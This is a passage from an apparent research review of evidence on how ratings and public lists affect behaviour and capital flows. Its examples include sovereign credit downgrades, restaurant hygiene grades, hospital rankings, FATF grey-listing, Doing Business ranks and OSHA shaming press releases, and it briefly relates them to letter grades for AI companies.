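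The researchers applied this reasoning to downgrades of countries between 1990 and 2013. They matched 73 companies at or above the ceiling with companies below it in the same country and year that were similar in characteristics such as size, debt, cash, foreign sales and dependence on government spending. In the year of the downgrade, the companies at or above the ceiling cut their investment from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%, while the matched companies cut theirs by 2.6 percentage points. The simple difference between these cuts is about 6.4 points. The researchers' preferred estimate, which corrects for imperfect matches, is 8.9 points.

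Borrowing also became more expensive. Gillum (2017), who summarised the study for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reports that within six months interest rates on the bonds of companies at the ceiling rose by 0.61 percentage points more than those of the matched companies, or $610,000 a year on a new $100 million bond. Net new borrowing by the companies at the ceiling fell from 7.5% of their assets to 2.4%, more than twice the fall among the matched companies, though Almeida and colleagues consider this evidence weaker than the evidence on investment. In a check that Gillum also reports, the two groups of companies behaved alike when a government got into financial difficulty but kept its rating.

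Unlike a trade between shareholders, this reduced the money that firms received and spent. The main reason is probably that rules and contracts refer to credit ratings, like those that require the pension funds to sell downgraded bonds. Banks and insurers must set aside more capital against lower-rated borrowers. Some bonds and loans carry a higher interest rate, or fall due early, if the borrower is downgraded, which can make the downgrade partly self-fulfilling. A lender may have to charge the downgraded steelmaker more even if it thinks the company is as sound as ever.

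Almeida and colleagues tested part of this explanation. International bank rules raise capital requirements in steps, so only some downgrades trigger a higher requirement. The researchers found larger effects for the downgrades that mattered most to these requirements, but they advise caution about that result because they had only 73 companies to divide into groups.

Timing also explains part of the effect. Countries tend to lose their ratings in a crisis, when companies can't easily sell shares to replace lost loans. A company that lost a grade in a good year might find the money elsewhere.

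The same design shows that a label can affect others besides the borrower that carries it. Adelino and Ferreira (2014) applied it to banks and found that banks at the ceiling cut their lending and raised their charges more than similar banks below it, including for foreign borrowers. A foreign borrower has no particular reason to want fewer loans when the bank's home country is in trouble, so the cause must lie mainly with the bank.

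Ratings can also bring money in. When Moody's changed its rating scale in 2010, American local governments received upgrades that reflected no improvement in their credit. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, used these upgrades to show that easier borrowing had a significant effect on local employment and growth.

### A letter in the restaurant window

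In November 1997 a television station in Los Angeles broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants out of 100 for years, but diners had not seen the results at the restaurant. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned a large A on a standard card.

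Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the inspection results of 13,544 restaurants with their quarterly revenue from confidential sales tax records for 1996 to 1998. Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene scores, and the estimate is precise enough to be convincing. Once the cards were mandatory, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for the average restaurant. A B raised it by about 0.7%, and a C lowered it by 1%.

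Everyone in the county could have seen the television report, so it might have made people fussier about hygiene even without the cards. But inspectors visited at random times, and some restaurants got their first card months after others, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants with and without a card in the same period. These restaurants compete, though, so if diners left places without a card for places with an A, the 5.7% is too high. Jin and Leslie also found signs that restaurant output in Los Angeles rose overall, so the cards may also have persuaded people to eat out more.

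Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display their grade card. In those cities, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners assumed a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet.

The cards also changed how inspectors scored restaurants. Before 1998 the scores formed a smooth curve, but afterwards there was a large spike at exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking occasional violations to lift restaurants that would otherwise have scored 88 or 89.

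The study's best-known result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced. Illness was already falling from that peak, including in neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced relative to central and northern California, though not relative to the rest of Southern California. Ho and Handan-Nader answered, in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, that adding two earlier years of data removes the evidence for an effect.

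Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue figures and say that they offer no evidence against them. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of Jin and Leslie's study and marks it "failed", but the result that failed to replicate was about illnesses. For now, it seems that grades probably affected where diners spent their money, but nobody has shown convincingly that they made the food safer.

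### Patients who can choose

Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, found an effect of US News & World Report's annual list of the best hospitals in each specialty, even though few patients say they use ratings, many go where their doctor sends them, and insurance often limits the choice. He used records of Medicare patients in California from 1998 to 2004 and in a sample of hospitals elsewhere from 1994 to 2002. Medicare patients suit this purpose because they can go to almost any hospital, and hospitals can't change the price they charge for them when their rank changes.

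When a hospital department rose one place in the rankings, its number of non-emergency patients and its revenue from them each increased by about 1%. When it overtook another hospital in the same state, the increase was 6% to 7%. Changes in rank caused the average department in the data to gain or lose 5% of these patients from one year to the next.

A hospital that is improving might attract more patients whatever its rank, so Pope tested this explanation in several ways. Rank had no effect on the number of emergency patients, who can rarely choose their hospital. Next year's rank was unrelated to this year's patient numbers, although the two would have been related if patients had already noticed the improvement themselves. Pope also compared hospitals that had different ranks but similar quality scores, which US News prints beside the ranks, and the effect of rank hardly changed.

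Patients were following a list based on a quality score that US News described as one third reputation among doctors, one third death rates and one third other measures such as staffing. But Pope found that reputation alone explained over 95% of the variation in the scores, while death rates explained less than 1%.

He couldn't tell whether patients read the magazine themselves or were referred by doctors who had read it. Referral by doctors would fit with the surveys in which hardly any patients say that ratings influenced them. A rating that the public ignores may still have an effect if it reaches the few people who advise everyone else.

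Pope's study covers only hospitals good enough to appear on the list. For labels that mark out the worst, he cites Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) on heart surgery in New York. The few hospitals that the state flagged as significantly worse than average lost patients, but those it flagged as better gained none. Jha and Epstein (2006) later found no change in market shares.

If Pope's hospitals are typical, the US News rankings moved over 15,000 Medicare patients and $750 million between hospitals in ten years. The hospitals gained or lost real revenue, though an average of $75 million a year is a small sum in American health care.

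### Why some ratings move more money than others

These effects are measured in different units, so it makes little sense to rank a restaurant's 5.7% against a steelmaker's 8.9 points. But money moved under fairly consistent conditions.

People responded to simple symbols they saw while choosing. Fund investors used the globes and ignored the percentile printed next to them, and diners used a letter on the door. *Digitizing Disclosure* tests the effect of display more directly, in work with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. Yelp then added an alert that appeared only for restaurants with poor scores, using the same threshold, and intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert repeated a score that was already on the site, which suggests that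 display itself mattered, although the study measured intentions rather than actual purchases.

A binding rule can give a rating influence even if nobody finds the rating vivid or persuasive. For example, the law can make a bank hold more capital when a credit rating falls. The effect of a rule depends on how much money is subject to it. ESG funds did obey their mandates, which are rules of a sort, but those mandates governed about 0.2% of the stock market.

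Customers also need an alternative before they can act on a rating. Diners can usually find another restaurant nearby, investors can easily switch mutual funds, and a patient planning a hip operation can travel to another hospital, but a patient in an ambulance can't. A poor rating does more harm, however, when the rated organisation has fewer alternatives. The companies at the sovereign ceiling suffered so much partly because they had nobody else to borrow from.

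It is less clear whether a rating has to contain new information. The restaurant cards did, since diners can't see into the kitchen and had not reacted to hygiene before. Investors in funds with an explicit sustainability mandate, about 2% of Hartzmark and Sussman's sample, did not react significantly to the globes, perhaps because they had already chosen their funds on those grounds. But other investors moved billions in response to the globes, even though the globes contained only public information. Old information can apparently move money if a label makes it much easier to use. A label that neither does this nor triggers a rule probably has to contain something new.

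Judged by these conditions, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) letter grades for AI companies have one clear advantage, which is that they are easy to understand. But customers have to look for them, the grades don't oblige investors to sell or lenders to stop lending, and much of the evidence behind them was already public. Switching AI models may be easy for someone who uses a chatbot at home but expensive for a business that has built its software around one model. The AI equivalent of the Yelp alert would be a safety grade next to the price on the page where businesses buy access to a model. The equivalent of a credit rating would be a grade that an insurer or a lender used to set its terms.

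## Countries on public lists: capital flows and reforms

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up, writes the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Each February, June and October, it publishes two lists of countries that fall short of these standards. The black list names countries that aren't cooperating, and FATF calls on all other countries to apply extra checks to them. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to a plan for fixing them. In February 2021, the black list included Iran and North Korea, and the grey list included nineteen countries, among them Pakistan, Panama and the Cayman Islands (Kida and Paetzold, 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*).

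Grey-listing imposes no formal restriction on transactions, so if money stays away from a grey-listed country, FATF has not ordered anyone to withhold it. Morris, Howell and de Koker (2021), in *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting*, report that since October 2019 FATF has explicitly said it does not call for "enhanced due diligence" (closer checks by banks) on these countries. It only encourages its members to consider the listing when they analyse risk.

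A country usually gets on the list after doing badly in an inspection. A team of about five experts visits for two weeks and grades the country on FATF's 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of how well its system works in practice. If at least 20 of the 40 grades are in the bottom two of four categories, or at least six of the 11 measures are "low", FATF puts the country under review. The country then normally has a year to improve before FATF can name it. FATF deals first with countries that have larger financial sectors, such as those with at least $5 billion in assets, so a very small country with equally poor controls may stay off the list.

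### How a warning becomes a barrier

Most banks in smaller countries can't send or receive dollars on their own, so they hold an account with a correspondent bank, a large international bank that passes payments on for them. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, explain that many of these large banks keep a table of country risks in their compliance software and typically update it only when FATF publishes its official statement. Once the table lists a country as grey, payments that used to go through automatically may wait in a queue until an employee checks them. The bank may also lower its limit on lending to the country or stop serving the country's banks.

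Suppose a correspondent bank earns $50,000 a year from a small bank's account but spends $80,000 on the extra checks. It will want to close the account even if it has no doubts about the small bank. Bankers call this de-risking, and it resembles the way the steelmakers were downgraded because their country was.

This is Lagarda and Verastegui's account of how banks work, and they test it only loosely. They show that the range of foreign counterparties sending bank messages into a country shrinks after the country is listed and partly widens again around delisting. This pattern fits their account but doesn't show that software or compliance costs caused it.

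Investors may also use the list as a rule of thumb. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement", because banks and investors enforce FATF's standards by avoiding the countries on its list. Some governments do attach rules to the list. Morris and colleagues note that the European Union adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk countries, but exempts some groups, such as its own members and most of the least developed countries. A country that leaves the grey list doesn't automatically leave the EU's list.

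A list of risky AI developers would probably have the most effect if cloud providers added it to the software that screens their customers, much as sellers of AI chips must check a buyer's country under export rules. This is an inference from the evidence on country lists.

### Six estimates in four units

The early studies, which Kida and Paetzold summarise, found little effect from listing. Kudrle (2009) found no consistent effect on tax havens' shares of offshore banking, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found none on yearly growth in cross-border bank claims. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) counted payments on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and found that listed countries received fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. Morse (2019) found a large fall in bank inflows. Kida and Paetzold, and most recently Lagarda and Verastegui,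 measured the loss as a share of GDP.

| Study | Data | Outcome | Estimated effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, yearly | Growth in bank claims | No consistent effect |
| Collin and colleagues | SWIFT messages, monthly, 2004–2014 | Number of payments received | 7–10% fewer |
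| Morse | 39 countries (10 listed), 2010–2015 | Bank inflows | About 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 emerging and developing countries, quarterly, 2000–2017 | Total capital inflows | Lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries (45 listed), quarterly, 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

These percentages are easy to confuse, even for specialists, because they measure different things. In a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies a loss of $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter, and Lagarda and Verastegui's implies a loss of between $325 million and $650 million. Morse's figure is a percentage of the inflows themselves. If the country's banks normally take in $1 billion a quarter from abroad, they lose about $150 million. The SWIFT figure covers only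 the number of payments, so a missing $200 remittance counts the same as a missing $200,000 invoice payment. Morris and colleagues misreport Kida and Paetzold's result as a 7.6% decline in capital inflows, when it is a decline equal to 7.6% of GDP.

Lagarda and Verastegui also convert their main results into annual terms, as a fall in bank inflows and in capital inflows of 0.6% to 0.8% of annual GDP. They seem to have divided roughly one quarter's loss by a full year's output. If inflows stayed lower by 2.3% of GDP for four quarters in a row, the country would lose inflows worth 2.3% of its annual GDP, so the annual figures may understate the loss.

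### Why the estimates differ

The early studies' imprecise measures are part of the answer. Yearly data obscure an effect that may be strongest within a quarter or two. Kudrle measured each haven's share of the offshore total, which can hide a fall if many havens lose business together. FATF's first list, in 2000, included 15 jurisdictions, among them the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama.

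The two most recent studies use quarterly data and try harder to separate the listing from everything else that moves money. Their basic model is

inflow = country effect + time effect + δ × listing + controls + error

where the inflow is a percentage of GDP, "listing" equals 1 in the quarters around the date when FATF lists the country and 0 otherwise, and δ is the effect they want to know. The difficulty is choosing the controls. Kida and Paetzold started with 37 variables, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and commodity prices, and by combining and transforming them produced 2,842 candidates. An algorithm called lasso picked the few that best predict capital inflows, and then separately the few that best predict grey-listing. The final regression includes both sets. The second selection matters because a variable that strongly predicts listing can distort δ even if it predicts inflows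 only weakly.

With this method, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, such as building a factory or buying a company, fell by 3.0% of GDP, and purchases of shares and bonds fell by 2.9%. They concede that the total "seems large". During the global financial crisis, only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly fall. The estimate also depends on how many quarters are counted on either side of the listing, rising from 4.8% with one to 7.6% with three and 8.2% with four. It is based on few cases, since only 28 of the 81 countries with enough data were ever on the list, and the listing quarters made up about 0.7% of the sample.

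Lagarda and Verastegui used the same method and unit as Kida and Paetzold but found an effect about a third as large. The mix of countries explains little of the gap, because their estimate for capital inflows to emerging and developing countries alone is only 2.5%. One possible reason is that Lagarda and Verastegui controlled for global changes in each quarter, whereas Kida and Paetzold controlled for them by year, which leaves more of the global variation in the data. Another is that Lagarda and Verastegui's data include more recent listings, and the grey list has become less severe.

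Morris and colleagues describe a change in how FATF lists countries. In the early 2000s, FATF hinted at economic isolation and gave countries little say in the process. Since February 2016, it has reserved the grey list for countries that have agreed to a plan, and investors have come to expect that listed countries will eventually be removed. Using yearly data on 173 countries, the researchers found that listing was associated with worse economic results mainly between 2008 and 2015. Since 2016, it has also correlated with some better results, such as higher stock-market values. Grey-listing may now be partly good news because it shows that a government has committed to reform. However, these findings come from a draft paper, and the researchers warn against reading the correlations as effects.

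The smaller estimate is easier to believe, but it has weaknesses. When Lagarda and Verastegui control only for country and quarter, the effect on bank inflows isn't statistically significant, as in the early studies. It becomes significant once they add US interest rates and other variables, and with the fullest set of controls the estimated loss is 2.1% to 2.3%. They conclude that controls strengthen the result, but US interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so controlling for the quarter should already have accounted for them. Some of the change may come from countries dropping out of the sample when data on a new variable are missing. Reassuringly, a second method, which lets the controls interact in more complicated ways, gave similar losses of 1.8% for bank inflows and 2.3% for capital inflows.

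Some of the missing money may still reach the country through money-transfer shops, informal networks or cryptocurrency, which these data don't cover. Kida and Paetzold looked for this in "net errors and omissions", the part of a country's international accounts that statisticians can't explain. It rose slightly at the time of listing, but by too little to account for the fall in inflows. They also found that residents sent about 3% of GDP less abroad in the quarter of listing, which partly offset the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui mostly find higher outflows, but their outflow results are shaky. They report the change in bank outflows at listing as a fall of 0.67 points in two tables and a rise of about 0.6 in another.

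### Who knows before the list comes out

A grey-listing is rarely a surprise. At least 27 weeks pass between the inspectors' visit and the meeting that discusses their report, and then the year of observation begins. FATF published its critical report on the United Arab Emirates in April 2020 and grey-listed the country in March 2022. Local officials and bankers may know about the problems even earlier. Kida and Paetzold found that money leaving a country surged a few quarters before its listing, which suggests that residents with inside knowledge are the first to move their money out.

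This makes it hard to say how much of the reaction is a label effect. Before the list is published, a bank might withdraw because the inspectors found poor controls, a reaction to the risk that would occur even if FATF had no list. It might also withdraw because it expects the listing to make its business there more expensive, which is a reaction to the label. Researchers can't distinguish these motives in the data, since both lead to withdrawal before publication.

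Lagarda and Verastegui therefore also estimate the change at the moment of publication. They use a regression discontinuity design whose cut-off is a date instead of a score. For each listing, they fit one line to the quarters before it and another to the quarters from the listing onwards, usually within a year on either side, and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Bank inflows drop by 1.25% of quarterly GDP at that point and capital inflows by 1.43%. When they use the date of the first public announcement as the cut-off, the drops are 1.55% and 1.60%.

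A country's defences against money laundering hardly change in the week when FATF publishes its list, so this drop is the closest these studies come to measuring the effect of the label alone. It probably understates the full effect, because some banks will have acted before the list came out. Quarterly data shrink the measured drop further, because a June listing comes in the last month of its quarter, after most of that quarter's money has moved.

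The main concern is that something else happening at the same time caused the drop. To test for this, Lagarda and Verastegui randomly moved the listings to other FATF publication dates 500 times. The drops estimated at those dates clustered around zero, far from the drop at the real dates. Global measures such as the oil price didn't jump at the real listing dates either. Inflows did dip slightly two quarters before listing. They found no significant overall trend before listing, but a test with so few events can miss a real one.

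When a country leaves the list, bank inflows rise by about 0.76% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 0.86%. These gains are 40% to 70% of the drop at listing, depending on the specification. Lagarda and Verastegui think recovery is incomplete because a bank that has closed its accounts in a country has to pay to set up the relationship again. Reopening an account means investigating the customer from scratch. Their estimate covers only the jump at delisting, so it excludes any money that came back earlier or later. In Kida and Paetzold's data, inflows start to recover within a few quarters of listing.

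### The United Arab Emirates and other countries that can afford it

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024 and seems to have suffered little. fDi Intelligence, a trade publication on foreign investment, reports that foreign investors announced record numbers of projects there in both 2022 and 2023. Western investment in financial and business services, which might have seemed most vulnerable, also reached a record high.

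This is weaker evidence against a grey-list effect than it looks. An announced project is a promise to invest, and the money may arrive years later or never. The figures also don't cover bank payments, where Lagarda and Verastegui find a clear drop. No one knows how many projects investors would have announced without the listing, so a country could set a record and still have lost some investment.

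But there are good reasons to expect the UAE to lose less than most countries. A correspondent bank that drops a small island's only lender saves the cost of the checks and gives up very little revenue. The same bank would lose a lot of business by leaving Dubai, so it pays for the checks and stays. Lagarda and Verastegui's results partly support this: bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries but only 0.9% in advanced economies. However, they also found bigger losses in countries that are more open to trade, and the UAE is a major trading hub. We can't tell from one country which of these factors matters more, but the UAE's case does show that the average loss is a poor predictor of any particular country's loss.

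### What investors do with a rank

Unlike the grey list, the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index ranked nearly every country, from first to about 190th, by how quick and cheap its rules made running a business. The Bank published the full ranking from 2006 until it ended the project after a scandal over the data. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) asked whether investors respond to the rank itself.

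Countries with better ranks attracted more foreign investment, but this may be because their rules were better. The ranking also measured rules as written, not as applied. One comparison with surveys of firms found that companies in some badly ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in better-ranked ones. To isolate the effect of the rank itself, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the rank.

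The researchers recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States, three quarters of them portfolio managers and all with more than five years' experience. Each read about an unnamed "emerging market economy" with economic growth of 7%, inflation of 6%, unemployment of 10% and income per head of $6,000. A control group got only these facts. A second group also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and a third group that it ranked 130th. The facts were based on India, whose real rank was 130 and whose prime minister was aiming for 30. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

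| Comparison | Difference in points | p-value | Difference with controls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 30 against rank 130 | 1.13 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 0.004 |
| No rank against rank 130 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 0.096 |
| Rank 30 against no rank | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Rank 30 scored about 1.1 points higher than rank 130, with or without controls such as the participant's job and experience. Nearly all of this gap came from the harm done by the bad rank, since the good rank brought no significant gain over no rank. The harm is less certain than Doshi and colleagues suggest. They write that it is significant at the 1% level in all four of their tests, but their table gives a p-value of 0.096 with controls. A good rank may still help, because with so few participants, the comparison without controls is consistent with a benefit of up to about 0.9 points.

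Bad ratings also mattered more than good ones for heart surgery in New York. For countries, the reason may be that one growing at 7% already looked attractive to investors, so a rank of 130 would have surprised them more than a rank of 30.

The experiment isolates the effect of showing the rank, including whatever it made investors believe about the country's rules. It can't show how much money would move as a result. Real investors have far more than four facts, so one more number should matter less to them. Doshi and colleagues also asked what return participants would want on the investment, which is closer to what a country pays for capital. Most said the question was too hard, and the answers didn't differ significantly between the groups.

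### Reforms to climb a ranking or escape a list

Governments often act as if being listed threatens capital flows, whether or not it does. Morris and colleagues cite work by Sharman (2009) on FATF's first list and similar ones, which found that St Kitts and Nevis, Vanuatu and the Cook Islands complied with international demands after economic damage that they blamed on being listed. Austria, the Cayman Islands, the Isle of Man and Mauritius complied because they feared such damage. Before-and-after comparisons miss reforms that countries make out of fear alone. FATF credits the pressure, noting that every jurisdiction it listed in 2000 and 2001 made significant progress and that the last one came off the list in October 2006.

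Doshi and colleagues tested whether publishing the Doing Business ranking sped up reform, using four indicators of how hard it is to start a company: the number of procedures, the days they take, their cost and the minimum capital. All four fell faster from 2006 than before. But governments had already been cutting red tape for years, so the researchers also allowed for a steady trend. With that adjustment, only two of the four results remained statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Cost was about 5% lower than the trend would predict, and the number of procedures was about 2% lower.

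This is weak evidence because all countries entered the ranking at about the same time, so none could serve as a comparison group. The ranking also began gradually, since the Bank had put its first data online in 2002 and published lists of the best and worst countries in 2005. Doshi and colleagues reasonably argue that this makes the contrast between before and after less sharp, and so makes an effect harder to find. But it also means that a worldwide trend toward deregulation in the same years could produce the same pattern.

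Stronger evidence suggests that governments chose reforms with the ranking in mind. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Each reform also raised a country with a committee by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for a country without one, so these governments seem to have picked the changes that counted most towards the score. The committees may not have caused the difference, since a government that badly wants to climb the ranking will probably both set up a committee and pass reforms. Doshi and colleagues also don't know when each committee started.

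India's government campaigned extensively to raise the country's rank. Narendra Modi blamed the previous government for the poor rank when he ran for prime minister, and after winning in 2014 he promised to lift India from around 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the department in charge published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. The government said it would cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also agreed on a 98-point plan with India's states and ranked them on how well they carried it out. Officials lobbied the Bank's staff for better scores.

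India later rose 30 places in a single year and entered the top 100. Modi celebrated in a speech, and his opponent Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them. Doshi and colleagues think that Modi would have been a reformer anyway, but that the index influenced which reforms he chose. Modi talked about his target on almost every foreign trip and said that the effort had helped attract record investment, a claim the study doesn't test.

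Governments may have tried to climb the ranking out of national pride as well as the hope of investment. In a separate experiment, Doshi and colleagues told Indian citizens that India ranked 130th and varied what they said about China's rank. People who learned that China ranked high considered India's rank more important and gave higher priority to improving the business climate. A government that hears this from voters has a reason to improve its country's rank even if investors ignore it.

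### Aid

Governments and international lenders also read these labels, but researchers know less about how they respond. Lagarda and Verastegui cite De Koker and colleagues (2023), who associate grey-listing with less development aid and less lending by international institutions. This association may simply mean that donors and FATF both react to bad government. Kida and Paetzold estimate that official inflows fall by 0.9% of quarterly GDP around a listing, compared with 3.8% for private flows in the same category. That category is mostly loans and credits, so the estimate is weak evidence about grants.

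Listing could even lead to more public lending if it drives away private lenders. Kida and Paetzold point out that a sudden loss of foreign money can drain a vulnerable country's reserves and push it to ask the International Monetary Fund for a loan. These loans usually come with conditions.

The connection is much clearer when a donor writes the score into its rules. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American government agency that gives aid to poorer countries with good policies, has used parts of the Doing Business index to decide which countries to fund. Its selection guide for 2015 included an indicator of how easy it is to start a business. Under such a rule, a country can lose its chance of aid because of a few extra days of paperwork. The agency began work in 2004, two years before the World Bank published its full ranking, so aid depended on the scores for individual indicators,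 not the overall rank that national leaders talked about.

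## Scrutiny and help: what inspectors and public funders do with low grades

A donor that withholds aid from a country with a low score punishes it and leaves it with less money to fix whatever lowered the score. Other public bodies respond to a low grade by sending inspectors, and some send money and experts. Punitive treatment penalizes actors for not improving, through fines, lost funding, extra paperwork or embarrassment, while remedial treatment makes it easier to improve, for example by paying for a specialist. Punishment gives everyone a reason to avoid a low grade, including actors that don't have one yet, but it can push the weakest into hiding problems they can't afford to fix. Help can reach those actors, but it does little to deter anyone else.

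Inspection can punish or help, since an inspector may fine a factory or show it how to guard a machine. It also finds problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, so an actor under closer inspection can seem to be getting worse when it isn't. The evidence comes from workplaces, power plants, schools and hospitals, and none of it covers AI developers.

### A press release about the factory next door

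The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the rest. The head of OSHA called the policy "regulation by shaming". About 1% of inspections end in fines that high. The releases went to local newspapers and the trade press. In April 2009, when a regional version of the rule was already in force, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

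Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened around sites fined just above the cut-off with what happened around sites fined just below it. OSHA never announced the cut-off, so employers had little chance to aim for it, and Johnson found no sign that fines bunched on either side. He looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, where managers and workers were likely to see the news, and counted the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years.

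Neighbours of sites just above the cut-off had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection, against an average of 2.3. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. To get the effect of an actual press release, Johnson divided one figure by the other:

effect of a press release ≈ −0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ −1.7 violations

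This is a fall of 73%, but the estimate is imprecise. The standard error is consistent with a fall of anywhere from 0.4 to 2.9 violations, and 2.9 is more than the average neighbour had. The effect was smaller over longer distances, at about 0.8 violations within 10 kilometres and 0.7 within 50, and it lasted for the full three years. Neighbours also had fewer of the serious accidents that trigger an inspection, which suggests that they became safer and hadn't just learned to pass inspections.

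The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) compares this with other research in which a normal inspection reduced later violations at the inspected site by 48%. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. That number depends heavily on the method, since Johnson's 2017 draft conservatively estimated 40 or more.

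The evidence on the shamed sites themselves is weaker. Sites just above the cut-off had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than sites just below it. But complaints and accidents trigger many inspections, and a press release may change who complains. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference shrank to 0.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Only 254 inspections remained, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. A study that looked only at shamed sites could therefore have missed most of the policy's effect. Sharkey and Bromley found a similar pattern with environmental ratings: American companies generally cut their toxic emissions when more of their peers had ratings.

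The neighbours may have feared OSHA's inspectors, their own workers or their customers. Violations of rules not cited in the press release fell by as many as violations of those that were, so the neighbours weren't just learning from the news what inspectors were looking for. Unions seem to have mattered more. Neighbours just above the cut-off had 0.46 fewer violations in areas where unions were strong, but no fewer where unions were weak. Johnson concludes that workers used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions and that employers made improvements to avoid such demands. This explanation is less secure than the overall effect, because the cut-off didn't assign unions at random and strongly unionised areas differ from others in many ways.

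### The watch list, before and after publication

From about 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept an internal "watch list" of plants with serious or chronic air pollution violations that neither the state nor the EPA had formally acted on within 270 days. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, and the broadcaster NPR obtained two editions in 2011. A former EPA official told the Center that the agency had kept the list private for fear that people would treat it as a "most-wanted list". The September edition had 383 sites, half of them in six states, according to KPBS (2011). The EPA then began posting the list every month.

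This makes it possible to separate the effect of being listed from the effect of being listed publicly, which few labels allow. Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, estimated that the probability of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points when a plant first went on the list, and by 15 to 23 points as a result of the public release. The first drop presumably came from closer attention by regulators, and only the second is an effect of the public label.

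John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told the Center for Public Integrity that local media, citizens and officials had also made inquiries about the plants after the release. He was campaigning for such scrutiny, so he had a reason to emphasise it. The list became public only once, and other changes affecting these plants in late 2011 could also have contributed to the fall.

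Most of the plants that answered reporters' questions said they had no idea why they were listed. The EPA had deleted the specific reasons from the published list, saying that disclosure could harm investigations. Some entries were errors, for instance when a state had forgotten to report that it had taken action. The EPA's *May 2013 CAA Watch List* (2013) warned that a listed plant may not have broken the law. A plant that doesn't know why it is on a list, or has done nothing wrong, can't do much to get off it.

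The list also put pressure on state regulators, who do most of the inspecting and looked slow to act if their plants appeared on it. Evans and Stafford (2019), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement*, found that the average state regulator acted to keep its plants off the list, with a larger change in Texas than in California. A state could do this by making a polluter repair its equipment within the 270 days, or perhaps by opening a formal case on day 269 and then doing very little, which would not make the air cleaner.

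### A status that a plant can repair its way out of

Nearly all the plants on the September 2011 list were "high priority violators", the EPA's designation for plants with particularly serious or repeated violations. The designation brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing the problem. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that received it in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and the pipeline leaked benzene. The next year the refinery had a small leak, similar to earlier ones, and the fine was twice as large because of its status. The refinery then made two investments in controlling and monitoring pollution, and its high priority status ended in 2013.

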